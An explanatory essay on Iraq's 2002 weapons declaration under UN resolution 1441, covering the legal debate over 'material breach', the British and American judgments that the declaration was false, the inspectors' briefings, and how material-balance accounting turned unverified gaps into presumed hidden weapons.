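# Iraq's 2002 weapons declaration and the mistaken judgment that it was false

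## What Iraq had to declare and what it handed over

On 7 December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration, a formal written account of about 12,000 pages covering its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its missiles. Its main claim was that Iraq had no banned weapons and no programme to make any. Within twelve days Britain's intelligence committee had judged the document inadequate and the United States had called it a material breach, meaning a violation serious enough to put at risk the ceasefire that ended the Gulf War of 1991. The two countries invaded Iraq in March 2003. A US-led search team, the Iraq Survey Group, then found no stockpiles and no active programmes. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, puts the team's size at about 1,500 people. Iraq's main claim had been correct, although parts of its account of past programmes and of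 its missile work were false or incomplete.

Iraq had filed false declarations before, so British officials assumed its new denials were false too. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, neither the intelligence committee nor policymakers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no banned weapons.

### Resolution 687 and the earlier declarations

In April 1991, after a US-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council passed resolution 687, which made a formal ceasefire depend on Iraq accepting disarmament. Iraq had to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, then let international inspectors remove, destroy or disable them. A new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles, while the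 International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled the nuclear programme. Squassoni (2003), in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress, counted almost 300 inspections at more than 1,000 facilities between May 1991 and December 1998. The inspectors destroyed 38,500 munitions and 480,000 litres of chemical agents, and uncovered a nuclear weapons programme with thousands of scientists, whose scale surprised specialists.

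Iraq made the inspectors' task much harder in the summer of 1991 by destroying weapons without them present, which the literature calls unilateral destruction. UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document of the inspection body that later replaced UNSCOM, gives the fullest short account. Iraqi officials told UNSCOM that they had kept some weapons for about two months after resolution 687. They said that in early July 1991 Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of military industry, ordered his staff to destroy what remained. The destruction covered filled bombs and warheads, bulk agents, precursor chemicals, missiles and launchers. Iraq also said that it had destroyed most of the paperwork, so UNSCOM had to work out how much Iraq had destroyed, and when, from physical remains and limited records.

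Iraq went further with its biological programme and hid that it existed. It turned its main production plant into a civilian factory to disguise the plant's original purpose. UNSCOM still had overwhelming evidence of the programme by early 1995. On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents on a large scale, but it still denied putting them into weapons. Hussein Kamel defected to Jordan a month later. Iraq then blamed him for the concealment and gave UNSCOM boxes of documents that he had stored at his chicken farm. In *An Initial Assessment of Iraq's WMD Declaration* (2002), Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which issues agreed intelligence assessments to ministers, put the collection at about 2 million items, including papers, photographs, microfiche and videos. Iraq had hoped that the documents would satisfy the inspectors, but although they gave a detailed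 view of the weapons programmes, they raised more questions than they answered.

The defection also brought new admissions, especially about biological weapons, and a new round of what both sides called "full, final and complete" declarations. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Sees Nothing New in Iraq's Arms Disclosure*, published in December 2002, describes three on the biological programme alone. Iraq itself declared the first void. UNSCOM rejected the second, of June 1996, as incomplete, and found the third, of September 1997, "deficient in all areas". When Iraq appealed, a team of experts met its officials in Vienna in March 1998 and read the same material for the third time.

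Iraq's record was better on nuclear weapons than on biological ones, so a reader in 2002 had much better grounds to distrust the biological chapters. By 1997 the IAEA had assembled what it called a coherent picture of the nuclear weapons programme, and Iraq's nuclear declaration of April 1998 agreed with it.

In October 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM send its American staff away, and in 1998 it increasingly obstructed inspections. UNSCOM withdrew on 16 December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. Early in 1999 UNSCOM and a UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim each listed the questions that Iraq had left open, and these lists became the standard for judging the later declaration. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but its inspectors did not start work in Iraq until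 27 November 2002. By then nobody had inspected for banned weapons on the ground for almost four years, apart from the IAEA's routine checks on Iraq's stored nuclear material.

### Paragraphs 3 and 4 of resolution 1441

All fifteen members of the UN Security Council voted on 8 November for *Resolution 1441* (2002), which brought the inspectors back. In the first paragraph, the Council found that Iraq had long been in material breach of earlier resolutions and still was. In the second, it gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply".

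Kirgis (2002), in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, traced the term "material breach" to the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which defines it as an unjustified repudiation of a treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its purpose. A state specially affected by such a breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. In Iraq's case, that would mean suspending the ceasefire, and a state that did so could argue that the Council's 1990 authorisation of force applied again. Kirgis also gave the opposing argument that only the Council could end the ceasefire, because the Council had made it. Under either view, what counted as a further breach mattered a great deal.

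Paragraph 3 gave Iraq 30 days to provide UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the Council with "a currently accurate, full, and complete declaration of all aspects of its programmes" for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, ballistic missiles and other means of delivery, such as unmanned aircraft. Iraq had to list any weapons, components and agents with their "precise locations", and describe the work of its research, development and production sites. It also had to declare its other work in the chemical, biological and nuclear fields, even if it said that the work had nothing to do with making weapons.

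That last demand covered a lot of ordinary industry, because much of the equipment in a chlorine plant or a fermentation hall is dual-use, meaning it has both permitted and banned uses. ZNetwork's *Misreporting Iraq's Weapons Declaration*, a critical commentary, recalls that Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNMOVIC, had warned the Council in October that declaring all this might be difficult in so short a time. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, told the Council after the vote that the sponsors had clarified that a late account of non-military programmes would not be a violation. The resolution itself contains no such allowance, so on paper leaving out a civilian laboratory counted as an omission, just as leaving out a warhead would.

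Under paragraph 4, two things together "shall constitute a further material breach": "false statements or omissions in the declarations" that Iraq submitted, "and" a failure at any point to obey the resolution and cooperate fully in carrying it out. A breach would go to the Council for assessment under paragraphs 11 and 12. Paragraph 11 required the chief inspectors to report any interference or any failure to disarm, and paragraph 12 committed the Council to meet at once on receiving a report.

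In its ordinary sense, the "and" in paragraph 4 means that a faulty declaration is a further material breach only if Iraq also fails to cooperate. This mattered in December 2002 because Iraq was letting the inspectors in. Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, reported prompt access to sites and no general pattern of delay. An omission in the declaration could therefore put Iraq in breach by itself if paragraph 4 required only one of the two conditions, but might not if it required both.

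The US Justice Department took the second view on the day of the handover. In a memorandum for the Vice President's counsel, *Whether False Statements or Omissions in Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Declaration* (2002), its Office of Legal Counsel argued that "and" here meant "or". American courts had often read the word that way where the purpose of a text required it. The Office also argued that requiring both conditions would lead to absurd results. Iraq could file an honest declaration and then attack the inspectors, or cooperate with every inspection while disclosing nothing, and in neither case be in further breach. The Office also relied on a United Nations press release, *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), whose summary of the resolution refers to "any false statement or omission" and omits the second condition.

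These arguments vary in strength. The press release is marked as being for the media and not an official record, so it is poor evidence of what fifteen governments agreed. The attack on the inspectors is a weaker example than it looks, because paragraph 11 would have brought it before the Council whatever paragraph 4 meant. The memorandum could have made the better argument that a declaration containing a lie already fails the demand of paragraph 3, so on a strict reading a single false statement could meet both conditions. The Office did not discuss what would count as a false statement or an omission, and it had not seen the declaration.

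On 25 October Britain's ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, assured the Security Council that paragraph 4 of the draft resolution did not make a false declaration or omission a cause for war on its own, according to the British record reproduced in the Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*. A week later he warned the American delegation that Russia, France and China might together veto the text because of this paragraph. He suggested dropping it and moving the words about false statements to paragraph 11. The paragraph stayed, but its link to the Council was tightened. A draft of 6 November, reprinted by the website Al-Bab, referred breaches for assessment under "paragraph 11 or 12", and the final text changed this to "paragraphs 11 and 12".

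Greenstock later told the Iraq Inquiry that the Americans had wanted to be able to find a material breach either in the declaration or in some further act. He also described the finished text as "equivocal on two issues": what should happen if Iraq did not comply, and who should judge whether it had. In early 2003 the United States and Britain drafted a second resolution, published by CBS News, in which they alleged both conditions, false statements and a failure to cooperate. The two governments therefore did not rest their case before the Council on the declaration alone, whatever the Justice Department thought sufficient.

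### The document and its readers

Iraqi officials delivered the declaration, on paper and CD-ROM, at eight in the evening at the Canal Hotel in Baghdad, the inspectors' base, according to a joint statement on the website of the IAEA (2002). It was in English, Arabic and Russian. The JIC put its length at 11,807 pages, while the CIA told Congress it was 12,200, in a passage that POGO's *We Know That You Know* quotes. The difference is probably a separate report on the monitoring system, which only the higher figure includes. RFE/RL's *Iraq Report* (2002) printed page counts from General Husam Muhammad Amin, the head of the Iraqi office that dealt with inspectors. His four weapons sections add up to 11,830 pages, or 12,180 with the monitoring report.

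Most of the declaration was supporting material. Scoop's *Initial analysis of Iraqi declaration next week* (2002) reports that Blix put the main part at about 3,000 pages, some 500 of them in Arabic. Much of the text was also old. The table combines Amin's page counts with what UNMOVIC, the IAEA and the JIC found when they compared the sections with earlier declarations.

| Section | Pages (Iraqi count) | Earlier text it drew on | Newer material |
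|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | about 2,400 | Declaration of April 1998 | A longer summary; an Arabic volume on 1991–2002 |
| Missiles | about 6,300 | Declaration of 1996 and updates | Projects of the past few years |
| Chemical | about 1,800 | Declaration of 1996 and updates | Further explanation of what became of precursor chemicals |
| Biological | about 1,330 | Declaration of September 1997 | A list of 40 sites |
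| Monitoring system | 350 | None identified | Whereabouts of cameras, sensors and tags |

The JIC noticed that the biological section even repeated the typing errors from 1997. Iraq had removed the names of people who had worked in the programme but noted that UNMOVIC could have them on request.

Members of the Security Council read different versions of the declaration. The United Nations' *December 6 Press Statement by Security Council President* (2002) records that the members agreed on 6 December that UNMOVIC should hold the declaration and, with the IAEA, screen it for information that could help others build weapons. Within days Colombia, which held the presidency, decided with American support that the United States would take a copy and reproduce it for the other permanent members, Britain, China, France and Russia. Iraq protested that this broke the agreement and gave the United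 States a chance to tamper with the text. Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, replied that the permanent members had the expertise to judge what was dangerous to circulate.

The permanent members had complete copies, while the ten elected members waited for an edited version of the main part. In *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*, the IAEA described its editing of the nuclear section as minimal and said it had removed descriptions of weapons technology and anything that could be used as a list of sensitive equipment to buy. The delay limited the elected members more than the cuts did. When Blix briefed the Council on 19 December, some members had had the working version for one day, and his analysts had spent most of their time preparing it.

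### Three kinds of claim

The declaration contained claims of quite different kinds, and a reader could not test them all in the same way.

Iraq's central claim was that it had no weapons of mass destruction when the inspectors left in 1998 and had not designed, bought, made or stored any since. It said all nuclear weapons work had ended in April 1991. No single document or site visit could prove that Iraq had no weapons, although one hidden weapon would disprove it.

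Most of the pages described what Iraq had made or imported before 1991, and what it had used, lost or destroyed. According to its own earlier figures, Iraq had produced at least 8,500 litres of anthrax and 2,850 tonnes of mustard gas by the time of the Gulf War. Inspectors could check this account against records, physical remains and witnesses. An error in it would not show that Iraq still had the anthrax.

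The newest material covered work since 1998 in civilian plants and on short-range missiles, which Iraq presented as permitted. Iraq could describe this work truthfully and still be reporting a violation. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) notes that Iraq declared two types of missile that had flown beyond the 150-kilometre limit in tests, and that it put the longest flight of one of them, the Al Samoud, at 183 kilometres.

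Everyday speech tends to blur three different judgments about these claims. A statement is *false* if it is untrue, as Iraq's denials of a biological programme were before July 1995. A declaration is *incomplete* if it leaves out something the rules require. For example, Blix noted that Iraq had omitted a table of imported growth media, the nutrients for growing bacteria, that it had supplied in 1999. A statement is *unverified* if the evidence does not settle whether it is true. Most of the open questions about Iraq's weapons were of this last kind. Blix told the Council that in most cases nothing contradicted Iraq's account, but supporting evidence was missing. Paragraph 4 of resolution 1441 mentions false statements and omissions but not unverified statements.

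Someone judging a declaration can make two kinds of error, a *false alarm* (calling a true declaration false) or a *missed violation* (accepting a false one). Given the same evidence, demanding more proof before believing a state leads to fewer missed violations but more false alarms. Before 2002, the best-known errors about Iraq were missed violations. Squassoni notes that American intelligence did not detect Iraq's nuclear programme until after the Gulf War, or its biological programme until 1995.

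## How governments and inspectors judged the declaration in December 2002

British and American officials had decided much of what they would criticise in the declaration before they could read it. On 29 November, eight days before the handover, the British Foreign Office listed seven subjects on which it expected the Americans to criticise the text, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016): ballistic missiles, biological programmes, chemical programmes, unmanned aircraft, mobile weapons facilities, discrepancies over munitions, and aluminium tubes. American officials raised all seven on 19 December. The Foreign Office also assumed that Iraq would keep hiding programmes whether it declared nothing or huge quantities of dual-use equipment.

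The Americans took their copy of the declaration on 8 December. The next day in Washington, Condoleezza Rice, President Bush's national security adviser, met Sir David Manning, Prime Minister Tony Blair's foreign policy adviser. Manning reported that she was confident the declaration would be a sham, and that the administration would in due course declare Iraq in material breach. She accepted that this would not be a ground for war.

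British intelligence also had reports by late November predicting that Iraq would leave out its banned weapons and try to swamp the inspectors with paper. According to the Butler Review, a British inquiry of 2004 quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, these reports shaped the JIC's attitude because the document was indeed very long. But a declaration that matched the predictions could not show whether Iraq had banned weapons. A state with no banned weapons would also list none, and resolution 1441 demanded an account of so much civilian industry that any serious answer would have been enormous.

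### Who had the text, and how much of it they could read

Inter Press Service reported that Washington sent copies to Britain and France on Monday 9 December and that Russia and China received theirs a day later. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, called the arrangement "unfortunate", according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). Dawn reported that the ten elected members of the Security Council received their edited version late on 17 December. The Council met on the morning of the 19th.

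Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff (DIS) had about a week to review nearly 12,000 pages before it finished its first assessment on 16 December. The JIC attached the assessment to its own paper two days later. The analysts had read the English text and whatever Arabic they had managed to translate. They had looked for the key Arabic passages but could not guarantee they had found everything of interest. They expected a UN translation on 24 December and understood that the Americans did not plan to produce a full translation themselves.

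Some of the untranslated pages were very important. The volume on nuclear activities from 1991 to 2002, the years in dispute, was largely in Arabic, and the DIS had not finished translating it. The best new evidence the analysts found of a possible violation, a December 2001 technical paper on three missile designs, was also in Arabic. Britain also lacked the half-yearly monitoring reports for 1998–2002, which Iraq had given to UNMOVIC in November. The declaration referred readers to those reports for missile tests and drones. An analyst who found nothing on recent work could not always tell whether Iraq had omitted such work or had described it in a document that Britain lacked.

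The JIC admitted that the untranslated parts might fix some of the deficiencies, but thought this unlikely. At its meeting on 18 December, members called the declaration "surprisingly bad" and said that analysing the annexes would be an enormous job. The verdict had reached Downing Street days earlier. Julian Miller, head of the staff that drafted the committee's papers, told Manning on 13 December that Iraq appeared to have made no attempt to answer UNSCOM's questions. On 16 December Blair told Bush that the declaration was "patently false".

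### The British yardsticks

The DIS checked the declaration against Iraq's earlier declarations, Britain's intelligence databases, and the dossier on Iraqi weapons that the British government had published in September 2002. The dossier stated that Iraq had usable chemical and biological weapons, some of them recently made, was still working on nuclear weapons, and had up to 20 missiles with a range of 650 kilometres.

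Comparing the declaration with earlier ones was sound. From that comparison and UNSCOM's 1999 report, the analysts could tell which material was new and which old questions Iraq had left unanswered. They found, for example, that Iraq offered nothing new on 550 mustard gas shells that it said it had lost, and that its list of biological sites omitted several dual-use sites that UNSCOM had monitored. Some other gaps were partly due to where Iraq had put the information. The JIC called the list of chemical sites incomplete because one plant, Ibn Sina, appeared in the nuclear section instead.

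The comparison with intelligence was much less sound, because the analysts assumed the intelligence was correct. They accepted what it corroborated, such as Iraq's description of its nuclear programme before 1991, and counted any disagreement against Iraq. The JIC faulted the declaration for not mentioning "transportable agent production facilities", which did not exist, and for not acknowledging any banned biological activity after 1991. It also judged that Iraq had understated the range of its L-29, a training jet converted to fly without a pilot, and how many test flights it had made.

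One of the committee's five key judgements was that the new material did not alter British assessments of Iraq's programmes. The method made a change unlikely, because if the databases wrongly recorded that Iraq had weapons, a truthful statement that it had none would fail the test, and each further truthful statement would look like another omission.

Another of the JIC's key judgements was that Iraq had made no attempt to deal with the points in the British dossier. The Iraq Inquiry criticised this for turning the dossier into a test for Iraq, when the UN, not Britain, should set the standard. The JIC itself noted that Iraq might feel it had answered the dossier in an earlier rebuttal. The judgement was also too sweeping. The dossier had said that Iraq had made at least 50 Al Samoud missiles and was deploying them, and on 20 December Miller reported that Iraq had admitted delivering 50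 to its armed forces.

The DIS used the resolution's own wording to conclude that the declaration was "neither current, accurate, nor complete". This was harsher than the evidence in its own paper supported, at least on the nuclear programme, where it found the account of the period before 1991 "largely accurate". The JIC judged the nuclear section to be "accurate as far as it goes, although not complete". It considered the section incomplete partly because Iraq had not addressed the claim, again from the dossier, that it had sought uranium in Africa.

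British officials also treated gaps in the declaration as evidence that it was false. Manning had told Rice on 9 December that if Iraq failed to address the discrepancies UNSCOM had identified, the allies would have a powerful argument that the declaration was "false and incomplete". A week later, in a note that the Iraq Inquiry quotes, Blair told his staff that the declaration was "plainly inconsistent with our intelligence" and that the task now was to show that it was untrue. Sir Richard Dearlove, head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, was already looking for a defector or other decisive proof. He put the chance of success at about 20 per cent, but the low odds did not lead anyone to ask whether the proof was missing because the declaration was true.

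### What the inspectors told the Council

Hans Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, briefed the Council on 19 December. Blix said that UNMOVIC could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's statement that it had no weapons of mass destruction. He noted that some governments said they had convincing evidence to the contrary, but UNMOVIC had none.

Blix still criticized the declaration. It contained little significant new information on weapons and little new evidence, so the questions listed in 1999 stayed open. Most were open only because evidence was lacking, including those on the mustard shells, the nerve agent VX and the biological agents that Iraq said it had destroyed. In "a few cases", however, UNMOVIC had information that appeared to contradict Iraq. Blix named only one, anthrax, and said Iraq's account of it "may not be accurate".

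He also described possible violations that Iraq had reported itself. It had repaired equipment destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision and installed it in a civilian chlorine plant. It had also kept using parts from an imported anti-aircraft missile in the Al Samoud, although UNSCOM had told it not to in 1994 and 1997. These disclosures could put Iraq in breach of its obligations, but they were evidence against the whole document being a deception.

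Blix told reporters afterwards that Iraq had missed an opportunity to supply evidence. He added that nobody could compile a 10,000-page report in a month without using a lot of old material, according to a transcript published by the IAEA (2002). ElBaradei said that Iraq was cooperating well on process, by opening doors, but needed to do much more on substance.

The IAEA reported that the declaration's account of Iraq's nuclear programme up to 1998 was consistent with what the agency's inspectors had established. Iraq had added clarifications but no new documents on weapons design or centrifuges, the two areas where the agency had asked for more. The main open question was whether Iraq was right that nothing had changed since 1998. The agency had detected no prohibited activity in 68 inspections since late November, but it was still waiting for the results of environmental samples.

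The IAEA and the JIC thus largely agreed on the older nuclear history, which both had good means of checking. They disagreed about the years after 1998. The agency held that inspectors still had to establish what Iraq had done in that period, while the British analysts thought that intelligence had already established it.

### The American finding of material breach

The US National Security Council debated the American government's wording on 18 December, the day before the UN Security Council met. The Iraq Inquiry recounts the meeting from the memoir of Douglas Feith, a senior Pentagon official. Bush said he thought war was inevitable, but worried that the term "material breach" would make people expect military action and start a debate about whether the breach justified it. Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, suggested making the case to the Security Council after Blix's next report,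 due on 27 January. Feith recalled Bush concluding that they now had what they needed to show America that Saddam Hussein would not disarm himself.

The American ambassador to the UN, John Negroponte, nevertheless told reporters that the declaration's "material omissions" amounted to "another material breach". Powell repeated the phrase that afternoon in a press conference, printed in full in *Powell Says Iraq Remains "In Material Breach" Of U.N. Obligations* (2002). He proposed further study of the declaration, interviews with Iraqi scientists abroad, more intensive inspections and more consultation, but did not announce military action. When a reporter asked about "material breach", he replied that perhaps too much had been made of it.

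Powell also went further than the inspectors he cited. He said they had information that "directly contradicts" Iraq's account in some cases, while Blix had said only that the information would appear to contradict it. Powell accused Iraq of failing to give adequate information about its purchases of aluminium tubes, which Iraq had covered at least partly in the missile section. He also said that Iraq, "most brazenly of all", denied having any banned weapons programmes, but this denial was the declaration's central claim and was correct.

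The same day, the U.S. Department of State's *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration to the United Nations* (2002) set out the charges. The table classifies each charge by the kind of support behind it. "Contradiction" means the charge was that an Iraqi statement conflicted with another Iraqi statement or with a technical judgment. "Gap in evidence" means Iraq had not proved its account. "Allegation from intelligence" means the charge depended on American reports of something Iraq had not declared.

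| Charge | Support given in the list | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq did not account for growth media sufficient for 26,000 litres of anthrax, as well as other agents | UNSCOM could not verify what became of at least 2,160 kg | Gap in evidence |
| Iraq makes fuels suited only to a class of missile that it does not admit to having | Iraq's own disclosure of the fuels | Contradiction |
| Iraq's larger-diameter missile does not stay within 150 km | A judgment that Iraq's claim is "not credible" | Contradiction |
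| Iraq ignored its efforts to get uranium from Niger | None | Allegation from intelligence |
| Iraq gave no new information on VX | A request by UNSCOM and outside experts in 1999 | Gap in evidence |
| Iraq did not show that it had lost or destroyed 550 mustard shells and 400 bombs able to carry biological agents | UNSCOM's report of January 1999 | Gap in evidence |
| Iraq never accounted for hundreds, possibly thousands, of tons of chemical precursors | None | Gap in evidence |
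| Iraq did not account for nearly 30,000 empty munitions | None | Gap in evidence |
| Iraq denied any link between its drones and chemical or biological weapons | Its admission in 1995 that it meant a pilotless MiG-21 to carry a biological spray system | Contradiction |
| Iraq has drones with the range and automatic flight to spray biological weapons | None | Allegation from intelligence |
| Iraq gave no information on its mobile biological facilities | None; Iraq had declared refrigeration vehicles and food-testing laboratories | Allegation from intelligence |

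Five of the eleven charges concern gaps in evidence. The State Department called all of them "material omissions", but in several cases Iraq had left nothing out. For example, it had said what happened to the mustard shells but had failed to prove it. Its statement was unverified, so it falls outside paragraph 4.

The three omissions alleged from intelligence were omissions only if the facilities, purchases and capabilities were real. American agencies disagreed about at least one of them, the uranium purchases. The State Department's intelligence bureau had called the reports of these purchases "highly dubious", and the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* notes that the CIA dropped this dissent from its analysis of the declaration.

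The strongest charges on the list were the ones that pointed to contradictions. The two about missiles raised technical questions that UNMOVIC inspectors soon tested. The charge about the MiG-21 comes closest to showing a false statement, because Iraq now denied what it had admitted in 1995. British analysts noticed the same conflict. But Iraq had tested the aircraft in 1991, so the charge was poor evidence that it had weapons in 2002.

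### The case for the American reading

The American reading was based on more than this list. The Council had asked for a full account of every programme and had already found Iraq in breach. Iraq had known since early 1999 which questions it needed to answer. A government that had disarmed and now faced invasion had good reason to search its files, name its witnesses and explain each discrepancy. Instead, Iraq resubmitted much of its old text, including some of the gaps that inspectors had already refused to accept.

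Iraq also had a long record of false declarations, and a later episode suggested that this had not changed. In 1998 an UNSCOM inspector at Iraqi air force headquarters found a document on how many chemical bombs Iraq had used in its war with Iran, and an official snatched it from her hands. Iraq handed it over only around the time of the declaration, after the Council had demanded it. Powell's scepticism was reasonable given this history, and even Blix said that declarations without evidence could not create confidence.

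These arguments support the view that the declaration was incomplete and that Iraq had not given the full account paragraph 3 demanded. They are much weaker evidence that Iraq had weapons, because a government can give a poor account of its past for many reasons, including lost records and fear of what full disclosure might reveal. Powell combined the two claims when he said that Iraq had to prove whether it had weapons of mass destruction, and then added, "We are convinced they do until they prove to us otherwise."

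### How other Council members read the same text

No other member of the Council endorsed the American finding on 19 December, though Britain came closest. UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002) reported that the British ambassador, Sir Jeremy Greenstock, said there was "no doubt" that the text contained omissions. But the Foreign Office had advised that an omission would not be a material breach by itself, and thought that a pattern of non-compliance over time was more likely to establish one. Jack Straw, the Foreign Secretary, told the Cabinet the same day that a false statement was not a material breach, although it could contribute to one. In the Council, Greenstock warned Iraq that withholding full cooperation could meet the second part of paragraph 4, which implies that Britain thought that part had not yet been met.

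Russia had welcomed the declaration on 8 December as confirmation that Iraq meant to comply. After the briefing its ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, complained that members kept hearing about continuing Iraqi programmes but saw no evidence. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq's Report Falls Short, Inspectors Say* quoted him as saying, "It's not a poker game". Washington replied that releasing its intelligence to the whole Council might let Iraq defeat the inspections. That was a real difficulty, but withholding the intelligence left the other members unable to check the charges that depended on it. An unnamed diplomat told the same newspaper that "lies alone are not enough for war" under the resolution.

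Syria's ambassador, Mikhail Wehbe, attended the meeting but took no part in it. He said the elected members could not evaluate a declaration they had not received in full. Some of them insisted on seeing the original. Iraq's deputy ambassador, Mohammed Salmane, said the declaration was complete and inspectors could verify it on the ground. The Council made no finding of its own and put off further discussion until early January, when its members would have had time to finish their analysis.

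### The update of 9 January

By the time the Council met again on 9 January, UNMOVIC had carried out 150 inspections at 127 sites. Blix (2003), in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council*, reported that inspectors had found no "smoking gun" and had not been refused access. He warned that this did not prove Iraq's case, since banned items could still be elsewhere.

He had become more critical of the declaration, calling it "rich in volume but poor in new information" and saying the new documents did not seem to help with any open question. Iraq had included information on VX that conflicted with documents UNSCOM had found earlier. Some of its figures differed from those in previous declarations. The air force document had not settled how many chemical munitions were missing. Iraq had also declared imports of missile engines and raw material for solid fuel, which violated UN restrictions,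 and inspectors had found engines that arrived as late as 2002.

Blix was equally dissatisfied with the lists of weapons personnel he had requested in December. Iraq had named 117 people in the chemical field, 120 in the biological and 156 in missiles, fewer than in its earlier declarations. He pointed out that fuller lists could have helped Iraq. If inspectors could show that former weapons scientists now did civilian work, that would lend some support to the claim that the programmes had ended.

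Like Powell, Blix put the burden of evidence on Iraq. He told the Council that a person accused of having illegal weapons may go free for lack of evidence, but a state that has used such weapons must present solid evidence if it wants others to trust that they are gone. He concluded less than Powell did from missing evidence. He said inspectors would have to report that the absence of an item was "not assured", and he stated explicitly that he had not asserted that banned items existed.

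The British and American governments did little to revisit their first judgment. The JIC had promised a fuller assessment of the declaration in December but never produced one, which the Butler Review found "odd" given how much depended on whether Iraq was in material breach. On 3 January the committee's chairman, John Scarlett, discussed with Manning which of its standing judgements needed retesting, and Iraq's weapons programmes were not among them. In Washington, the National Security Council had instructed the CIA in December to prepare a public response to the declaration. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*, that work became the basis of Powell's February speech to the UN, which presented the American case against Iraq.

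## How unaccounted-for material came to be counted as hidden weapons

Inspectors had calculated the largest quantities in the American list of December 2002, such as growth media for 26,000 litres of anthrax, by adding up what Iraq had made or imported and subtracting what they could show it had used, lost or destroyed. They reported the rest as "unaccounted for", meaning that neither records nor physical evidence showed what had happened to it. Iraq might have hidden this material, but it might also have poured it into the desert in 1991 or never made it.

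### The material balance

Inspectors call this kind of account a material balance, and it has a simple form:

*unaccounted for = made or imported − used or lost − destroyed with proof − still held*

In its working document of 6 March 2003, UNMOVIC sorted about 100 open questions into 29 groups. For each group it gave Iraq's account, UNSCOM's findings, its own assessment and the steps Iraq could take to settle the matter. The table uses the document's figures, in tonnes, for mustard gas and the sarin family of nerve agents.

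| | Mustard gas | Sarin-type agents |
|---|---|---|
| Made before 1991 | 2,850 | 795 |
| Used up to 1988 | −2,070 | −650 |
| Discarded during production | −100 | – |
| Destroyed by bombing in the Gulf War | – | −35 |
| Destroyed under UNSCOM's supervision | −596 | −127 |
| Remainder | 84 | −17 |

The mustard gas column leaves 84 tonnes unaccounted for, close to UNMOVIC's estimate of up to 80 tonnes in 550 artillery shells and up to 450 aircraft bombs. The sarin column ends at minus 17 tonnes, which would mean Iraq got rid of more than it made. UNMOVIC attributed this to rough figures, since Iraq had estimated the agent in its munitions from average loads. But a count of the munitions leaves about 4,800 rocket warheads and 12 bombs missing, enough to hold about 40 tonnes of the agent. Inspectors had also destroyed more thionyl chloride, an ingredient of several chemical weapons, than Iraq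 had declared.

If the records show that more material was destroyed than ever existed, they plainly contain a bookkeeping error. The same kind of error can also leave material unaccounted for, which looks like a hidden stock.

Small errors can also change the result greatly, because it is a small difference between large numbers. If Iraq overstated its mustard gas production and understated its wartime use by 5 per cent each, the balance would show nearly 250 tonnes that did not exist, about three times the actual gap.

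Iraq's records could not rule out errors of that size. Iraq gave inspectors mustard gas production and filling records only for 1987 and 1988. Between 1992 and 1998 it raised its count of R-400 bombs from 1,200 to 1,550. UNSCOM asked Iraq's main foreign suppliers how many shells and rockets they had delivered, but they did not provide the information. According to the Australian Parliament's *The Baseline Intelligence*, a review of the pre-war evidence, Iraq had estimated how much biological agent it produced and then calculated from that estimate how much growth media it had used. Inspectors therefore could not use either figure to check the other.

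Unilateral destruction distorts a material balance more than anything else, because inspectors don't count destruction they can't confirm. A state might make 100 tonnes of an agent, fire 70 and pour the other 30 into the ground without keeping records. If soil samples convince inspectors that 10 of those 30 tonnes were destroyed, they will report 20 tonnes unaccounted for, although nothing is left. Iraq was in much the same position. According to the Australian Parliament, Iraq declared that it had blown up or melted 29,668 munitions in July 1991, and UNSCOM accepted that about 13,660 of them had been destroyed.

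The inspectors also made mistakes. UNMOVIC's *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* acknowledges that in October 1991 they supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs without recognising that they were made for biological weapons. The next year they examined fragments of biological munitions that Iraq had passed off as chemical ones. As a result, the biological account did not show that these weapons had been destroyed. In early 2003 Iraq dug up a firing range and uncovered evidence of earlier destruction, which raised the number of biological bombs that inspectors could confirm as destroyed from 24 to 128, out of 157 declared.

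### Anthrax

The material balance had already helped expose one Iraqi lie. UNSCOM's questions about imported growth media helped force Iraq to admit in July 1995 that it had produced biological warfare agents. But missing growth media could only suggest past production, and the question in 2003 was whether any of those agents still existed.

Iraq declared 8,445 litres of anthrax, made up of 20 litres from the Al Salman research site in 1989 and 8,425 litres from Al Hakam, its main plant, in 1990. An annual report from Al Hakam supported the 1990 figure. UNSCOM doubted that this was the whole amount, so it estimated how much Iraq could have made. It calculated that the available fermenters, the tanks in which bacteria grow, could have produced 22,000 to 39,000 litres, and that the growth media Iraq had not accounted for could have produced 15,000 to 25,000 litres. Neither estimate is evidence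 that Iraq made that much.

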